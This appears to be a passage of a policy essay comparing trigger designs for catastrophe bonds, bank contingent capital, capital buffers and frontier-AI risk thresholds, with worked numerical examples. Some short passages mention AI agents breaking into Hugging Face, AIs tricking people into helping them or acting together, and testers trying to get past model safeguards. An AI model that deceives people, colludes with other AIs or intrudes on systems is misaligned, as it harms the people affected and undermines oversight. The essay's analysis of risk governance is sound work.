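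Readers of AI Frontiers raised similar doubts about Reti and Weil's example of an AI system that gains control of resources. One asked what would happen if the money were in the account of a person who followed the AI's instructions. The reader also asked about an AI that tricks someone into helping it, several AIs from different developers acting together, and a person who uses AI to obtain a biological weapon and releases it. Using court awards or industry totals as the trigger does not resolve these questions, because someone still has to decide which losses AI caused.

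A loosely worded trigger based on access to resources might have fired falsely when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because nothing reported about the attack suggests losses on the scale a catastrophe bond is meant to cover.

Reti and Weil think the market should find a workable trigger by experimenting. They expect the first bonds to be small and made to order, and think real incidents would be the most convincing test of a trigger. This approach is reasonable for moderate losses, but for very rare and severe ones, decades may pass before any incident tests the trigger, or the first incident to do so may cause enormous harm.

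### Who knows the risk?

Even with a good trigger, a developer would know more about its models than the people buying its bonds. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% yearly chance of causing a payout and half have a 5% chance. If investors cannot tell them apart, they will price every bond for a 3% chance. The safer developers then pay too much and may drop out, which leaves the riskier ones and pushes the price towards what a 5% chance would justify.

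Reti and Weil would address this with a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a score based on independent safety assessments. Developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon, and any developer selling bonds would have to publish information and accept outside audits. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reply that such bonds cannot replace the costly work of setting standards, assessing risks and auditing companies, because they depend on it. They add that catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of insurance cover against cyberattacks.

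A rough index could still be useful for setting a price. If it is slightly wrong, the developer pays slightly too much or too little, whereas a small error in a trigger can decide whether victims receive the whole payout or nothing. Trout similarly argues that insurers can use even crude proxies, such as a company's size and the industry it serves, to charge riskier businesses more and so discourage them from growing too fast, although these proxies do little to reward extra care.

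At the proposed starting size, however, the reward for a good score would be tiny. One developer's share of the $500 million in cover is $100 million, so the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon would be $4 million a year. For comparison, Reuters put OpenAI's value at $840 billion in early 2026. With $2 billion of cover for each developer, the minimum that Trout would have the law require, the difference would be $80 million a year. That might matter to a finance director, but it probably wouldn't persuade a developer to delay an important model.

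Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this too would be informative, because the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because the trigger was vague, the product was complicated, or an AI disaster would hit their technology shares at the same time, and nobody could tell from the lack of buyers alone which reason applied.

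### After an extreme catastrophe

Some AI disasters might leave nobody to pay. One reader of AI Frontiers objected that after the worst of them "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry". Even if all three survived, the damage could far exceed the bond. Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, and a $500 million bond would cover 0.5% of that.

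Reti and Weil reply that prevention is at least as important as the payout. Developers would have a financial reason to be safer beforehand, and Reti and Weil think the same precautions would make even human extinction less likely. This is a fair answer for precautions that reduce both risks. But the bond's price would barely reflect the risk of extinction, because an investor who expects to lose everything else in such an event has no reason to charge extra for losing the bond as well.

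Trout and colleagues see catastrophe bonds as one possible part of a larger arrangement, alongside a government guarantee and an insurer owned jointly by the AI developers. Their precedent is American nuclear power. After an accident, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, with government backing beyond that. The scheme pays actual claims, so it doesn't need a proxy. A similar scheme for AI would still need someone to establish that AI caused the losses, and victims could wait a long time for that finding.

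## Which designs limit the damage when proxy and harm diverge?

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed harm is than an unnecessary response. Once the threshold is set, a second measure or a better payment formula can reduce the remaining errors without requiring anyone to make a decision on the day. Inquiries, non-binding guides and overrides can correct mistakes that nobody anticipated when designing the formula, but most of them also let officials delay a costly response.

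### Where to set the threshold

If a response fully prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

probability of harm × cost of harm > cost of the response.

If a harm would cost 50 times as much as the response, acting is justified whenever the chance of harm is above 2%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 20 of them harmful, the trigger caught 16 harmful cases and fired falsely 49 times. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 19 harmful cases but produce 196 false triggers. That adds 147 false triggers for 3 more harmful cases caught, or 49 for each. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing one harm, minus the burden of the response that prevents it, is greater than the burden of 49 false triggers.

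The table gives the net gain from each threshold, with the cost of one response as the unit.

| Cost of one harm | Net gain, original threshold | Net gain, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 255 | 165 |
| 50 | 735 | 735 |
| 100 | 1,535 | 1,685 |

When a harm costs 20, the original threshold does better than the lower one, because catching the last 3 harms costs more than it saves. The lower threshold still does more good than having no trigger, so a regulator who didn't compare the two thresholds might be satisfied with it.

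Insurance researchers have a similar method. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2025) lists several ways to measure basis risk. One of them assigns a penalty to each combination of loss or no loss with payout or no payout, then weights each penalty by how often the combination occurs.

It is hard to agree on how to weigh needless conversions against missed ones. McDonald (2011), in *Contingent Capital with a Dual Price Trigger*, argues that a CoCo that converts at a healthy bank does little damage, since the bank can buy back the new shares and issue new bonds, whereas one that fails to convert at a sick bank does not serve its sole purpose. That favours a threshold that triggers conversion early. But McDonald adds that weighing the two errors properly requires a theory of how much capital a bank should have, and that no quantitative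 theory supports a requirement of 8% over, say, 15%.

### A second measure

Suppose a second proxy has the same 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the first, and the two make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Harms caught out of 20 | False triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy, original threshold | 16 | 49 |
| One proxy, lower threshold | 19 | 196 |
| Either proxy is enough | 19 | 96 |
| Both proxies must cross | 13 | 2 |

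Letting either proxy trigger the response catches as many harms as the lower threshold, with about half as many false triggers. Requiring both proxies almost eliminates false triggers but misses 7 harms. As with METR's set of benchmarks, the benefits are smaller if the two proxies tend to be wrong in the same cases.

McDonald's bond converts into shares only if the bank's share price and an index of financial companies both fall below set levels. In his example, a bank issues a five-year bond when its share price is $100 and the index is at 100. Each $1,000 bond converts into 20 shares if the share price falls below $50 and the index falls below 90. The bonds therefore convert when the whole industry is in trouble, but a badly run bank can still go bankrupt in good times, which gives its managers and creditors a reason to be careful. A trigger meant to contain a general crisis should not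 convert the bonds when one bank fails alone.

The index condition can delay conversion when it is needed. Suppose the bank's shares reach $50 while the index is still high, and the index reaches 90 only when the shares have fallen to $20. The bank gets no debt relief during that fall, and the holder of a $1,000 bond ends up with shares worth $400. If the bond is due for repayment in a few days, its holders would gain $600 per bond by keeping the index above 90 until then. McDonald suggests averaging the index over several days to make such manipulation harder, although that could delay conversion further.

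He also estimated what investors would charge for the risk of late conversion. In his simulations, which leave out bankruptcy, a bond with only a share-price trigger would pay about the risk-free interest rate. Adding the index trigger raised the annual rate by up to 1.6 percentage points.

McDonald compares his bond with a 2009 proposal from a group of economists, the Squam Lake Working Group. Their bonds would also need two conditions, but one was a declaration by regulators that a systemic crisis had begun. Regulators can consider things that an index leaves out. However, announcing a crisis might start or worsen a panic, so McDonald expects they could hesitate until it was too late. He concludes that market triggers tend to fire when they should not, while triggers that depend on regulators or accounting figures tend not to fire when they should.

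He is not enthusiastic about his own design either. He found no persuasive evidence that CoCos of any kind are better than making banks raise more money from shareholders upfront, which requires no trigger. He sees the main disadvantage of that requirement as political, because banks resist it and CoCos offer a compromise.

### Payouts that fit the loss better

A payout can also match the loss more closely without a second condition. Maier and Scherer look for the payout that minimises the average of

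(*a* × shortfall)² + (*b* × overpayment)²,

where *a* and *b* are the weights on paying too little and paying too much. Squaring makes large gaps count for much more than small ones.

Suppose that when the trigger fires, a farmer has lost 100 half the time and nothing the other half. If shortfalls and overpayments matter equally, the best fixed payout is 50, the average loss. If a shortfall is three times as bad as an overpayment of the same size, the best payout is 90. That covers nearly all of the farmer's loss when there is one, but the insurer pays 90 for an average loss of 50 and has to recover the difference through the premium.

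The same method can tailor the payout to each customer when a policy's payout varies with the index. In one of Maier and Scherer's examples, 50 farms have insurance based on their combined harvest. The harvest of a farm in the middle of the region closely tracks the total, so its payout should rise steeply as the total falls, while the payout for a farm at the edge should rise more gradually.

This method takes the trigger conditions as given, so it cannot help a farmer whose crop fails when the trigger does not fire. Clarke's cautious farmer refuses insurance because of that risk. Maier and Scherer note that when losses can be extremely large, parametric cover should generally supplement ordinary insurance.

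A better index can reduce missed triggers too. In *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (September 2026), Ery and Koch proposed a hybrid of a parametric and a modelled-loss trigger for German windstorms. Their formula raises the highest wind speed in each zone to the power of 7.8, multiplies the result by the value of insured property there, and adds up the results for all zones. Wind speeds that are 10% higher therefore roughly double the predicted damage.

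Across 20 storms from 1999 to 2020, the formula accounted for 93% of the variation in insurers' total losses. Three simpler triggers, two of them similar to triggers in earlier bonds, accounted for 69% to 74%. Some of this advantage comes from fitting the exponent to those same storms. The exponent changed little when Ery and Koch left out two storms at a time, but they had too little data to test the full model on new storms.

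The formula fitted two storms badly. It underestimated the losses from Friederike in 2018, perhaps because the storm affected a larger part of the country. It overestimated the losses from Xavier in 2017, which crossed Germany quickly and gave its strong winds less time to do damage. Adding a storm's size and speed of travel might fix both errors, but with only 20 storms it would be easy to fit the formula to chance features of those storms.

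The whole calculation is public, unlike the commercial models behind most modelled-loss bonds, so investors and the sponsor can each check it. All the judgements are made when the formula is written, before the storm, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the damage deserves a payout. The drawbacks are that the formula is complex and that the industry's losses still differ from those of any one insurer.

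### An inquiry before the full response

A trigger can start an inquiry instead of the full response, as when a compute threshold leads to tests of an AI model. Suppose an inquiry takes a tenth of the resources of a response, and the lower threshold from the example triggers 215 inquiries, 19 of them into harmful cases. Investigators recognise 17 of the harmful cases and wrongly judge 10 harmless ones to be harmful, which leads to 27 responses. The inquiries use the resources of about 22 more, for a total of 49. The original trigger led to 65 responses and caught only 16 harms, so the inquiry design uses fewer resources and is more accurate.

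That assumes officials act on what they find. If they put off a third of the responses, they prevent only about 11 of the harms, fewer than the crude trigger did. Adding judgement to a trigger narrows the gap between proxy and harm, but the central difficulty is that it also weakens the commitment that was a main reason for having a trigger. Officials who prefer to delay can use the inquiry to do so. The watch lists that American bank regulators kept around the 2008 crisis had the same weakness.

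A default can preserve some of the commitment by making the full response automatic if the inquiry has not cleared the case by a fixed date. Delay then no longer favours inaction, because officials have to act to stop the response. Under Magic's policy, for example, the company would halt development if its dangerous-capability tests were not ready. But the date has to allow time for a proper inquiry, or the default will turn many false triggers into full responses.

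### Responding in stages

Carrying out only part of the response at first also limits the cost of a false trigger, as in the escrow arrangement Reti and Weil suggest for AI catastrophe bonds. For a government that needs cash quickly, a $100 million bond could pay $30 million at once and the other $70 million after inspectors confirmed the damage, so a false trigger would cost investors $30 million.

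Confirming losses after a trigger is met brings back some of the slow assessment that parametric insurance was meant to avoid. Maier and Scherer mention a lighter version, in which regulators may require policyholders to show that they had a loss, but not necessarily how large it was. Either version stops full payouts to people who lost nothing, but neither helps people whose losses don't set off the trigger, because losses are checked only after it is met.

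The size of a response can also depend on how far the proxy has passed its threshold. McDonald describes a later proposal by Mark Flannery in which only enough CoCos convert to return the bank to its target. If the target is $4 billion and the market value of the bank's shares falls to $3 billion, $1 billion of CoCos convert and the rest stay as debt.

Gradual responses also make small measurement errors less expensive. In the MultiCat bond, a difference of about 3 millibars was worth $50 million. If the payout had risen linearly from zero at 932 millibars to $100 million at 920, the same difference would have been worth $25 million. Mexico and its investors would still have had a reason to care about every millibar in that range, but each would have changed the payout by only about $8 million.

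### A guide that does not bind

Bank regulators use a formula to guide their response, but they don't have to follow it. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up when lending grows too fast, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a later crisis. The usual measure of excess lending is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between the ratio of private borrowing to national output and that ratio's long-term trend.

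The recommended buffer is zero when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when it is 10 points or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8.

If private borrowing is 166% of GDP and the trend is 160%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the recommended buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would then need $1.25 billion more capital.

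National authorities can depart from the formula when they set the countercyclical capital buffer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) describes the formula as a common starting point that does not always work well. Authorities must calculate and publish the result, but they can give more weight to other evidence, such as asset prices or surveys of lending conditions, as long as they explain their decision. The ECB (2019) calls this approach "guided discretion".

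One reason for discretion is that the ratio can rise when nobody has borrowed more. If borrowing is exactly on its trend of 160% of GDP and output falls by 4%, the ratio rises to about 167%. The formula then gives a buffer of almost 1.5% in a recession, when higher capital requirements could do the most damage to lending.

Another reason is that authorities cannot know the trend very well at the time. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) used several statistical methods to calculate the American gap for each quarter from 1980 to 2010, first with only the data up to that quarter and then with the full record. The revisions were typically about as large as the gap itself. With most methods, the early and final estimates put borrowing on opposite sides of its trend in 25% to 40% of quarters.

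A trend line is least certain at its end, because only later figures can show whether a recent rise was lasting or a temporary boom. A regulator always has to use that end. Corrections to the underlying statistics had little to do with this uncertainty.

Edge and Meisenzahl then assumed that regulators would impose a buffer when a reading was in the highest tenth. Under every method, the final estimates confirmed at most 40% of the real-time alarms. For late 2001 and mid-2003, many methods would have triggered a buffer that the final figures did not support. If regulators had required 2 percentage points more capital and banks had kept another point as a precaution, banks would have been $58.8 billion short of capital in 2001 and $67.3 billion short in 2003. Edge and Meisenzahl cite one estimate that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital, which implies about $109 billion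 less lending in 2001 and $125 billion less in 2003. A buffer of half a percentage point, with no precautionary margin, would have left a shortfall of only $1 billion to $2 billion.

These alarms count as false only because a later estimate disagreed with them. The final trend includes the lending boom before the 2008 crisis, which probably makes borrowing in 2003 look less unusual than it did at the time. If regulators had demanded more capital in 2003 and kept the requirement in place, the extra capital might have been useful in 2008. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but argues that some misunderstand the purpose of the buffer. It also argues that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises.

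A non-binding guide lets a regulator ignore a misleading signal after a recession, but also an accurate one during a popular boom. Requiring her to publish the figure and explain her decision puts some pressure on her, though much less than a rule would. The Basel Committee also let authorities raise the buffer with up to 12 months' notice but lower it immediately. The notice gives banks time to raise money, but a warning that comes less than a year before a crisis may be too late.

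A narrower response also reduces the damage from false alarms. BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee, publishes rules for a sectoral version of the buffer, which applies to only one kind of lending, such as home loans. If regulators misjudge the housing market, a buffer on home loans does not directly affect loans to manufacturers.

### Overrides that can only tighten

The Basel Committee gave regulators less freedom over loans to borrowers in other countries. If Sweden sets a 2% buffer on loans to Swedish borrowers, Germany's regulator should require German banks to hold at least 2% against their Swedish loans, and may require more if it thinks Sweden has been too lenient. Germany is expected to match Sweden's buffer only up to the standard maximum of 2.5%. Without this rule, foreign banks could undercut Swedish banks and keep the boom going, which would discourage Sweden from setting a buffer.

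The same principle could apply to other triggers. Officials could be allowed to respond even when the proxy has not crossed the threshold, but not to cancel the response when it has. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose officials used this power to catch 2 of the 4 missed harms and acted on 10 harmless cases by mistake. That would be 5 false alarms for each extra harm caught, far fewer than the 49 under the lower threshold.

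A one-way override, which lets officials trigger responses but not cancel them, suits officials who tend to delay. If they never use it, the original trigger still works, so their delay cannot make the outcome worse than it would be under the rule alone. A power to cancel responses lacks this safeguard. The overrides in the EU's AI Act work in both directions.

If an override can only tighten the response, nobody can use it to correct a false trigger. It also produces more responses overall, so lawmakers may want a less sensitive threshold than they would choose without it. And the people who bear the losses from a response have less certainty, as Credit Suisse's bondholders discovered.

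### Changing the threshold on a timetable

A fixed threshold can become wrong as conditions change. Suppose an insurer has a catastrophe bond that pays when a storm costs it more than $100 million, and its business grows by 10% a year. Two years later, a storm that would once have cost it $90 million costs $109 million and triggers the bond. Investors now carry more risk than they agreed to. Ery and Koch note that bonds tied to the sponsor's own losses deal with this through yearly resets, which in this case would raise the threshold to $121 million.

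Maier and Scherer's simulation of insurance against cloud-computing outages has the opposite problem. They assume outages grow longer over five years, roughly in line with an industry report. On their assumptions, the average outage grows from about 9 hours in the first year to 19 in the fifth, and a small customer's loss rises from about 40 units to about 62. A policy that still paid the first year's average loss would leave that customer about a third short in the fifth year.

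Officials can also use a reset to weaken a trigger, as the thrift regulators did in the early 1980s. Fixing the reset date in advance makes this harder, because officials cannot choose to reset the trigger when a particular bank or company is in trouble. A reset by formula, like the insurer's, leaves them even less discretion, but it works only for changes that somebody foresaw.

McDonald's bond would mature after five years, giving regulators a natural date to reconsider how much capital the bank needs before it issues a replacement with new triggers. Investors know that nobody will change the terms of the bond they hold. But a mistake in those terms can last for five years, which would be a very long time for a threshold on AI capability.

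### Testing the safeguards as well

The designs so far are attempts to measure danger better. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, proposes that AI developers also measure their safeguards. When an indicator of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test, crosses a threshold, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach a matching level. The developer chooses each pair of levels so that the remaining risk stays within a limit it stated in advance.

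Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model for a serious crime, and without safeguards it would give 20 of them (2%) the help they need. If the developer's limit is 2 people a year, its safeguards may fail at most 10% of the time. Without safeguards, a new model would help 100 of them (10%), so its safeguards may fail at most 2% of the time. If testers get past them in 5 of 100 attempts, the developer has to improve the safeguards before releasing the model.

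A paired threshold defines the required response more precisely than OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, where the company itself decides which safeguards are adequate. An outsider who knew both results could check whether the company had kept its promise. The company could also comply by improving its safeguards, so it would have less reason to make its model look weak on the capability test.

But the safeguard test is a second proxy and has its own errors. If all 100 attempts to get past the safeguard fail, the safeguard's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the test would not establish that the rate was below 2%. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would need about 150 failed attempts in a row, and the attempts would have to be independent and made by testers as skilled and persistent as real criminals.
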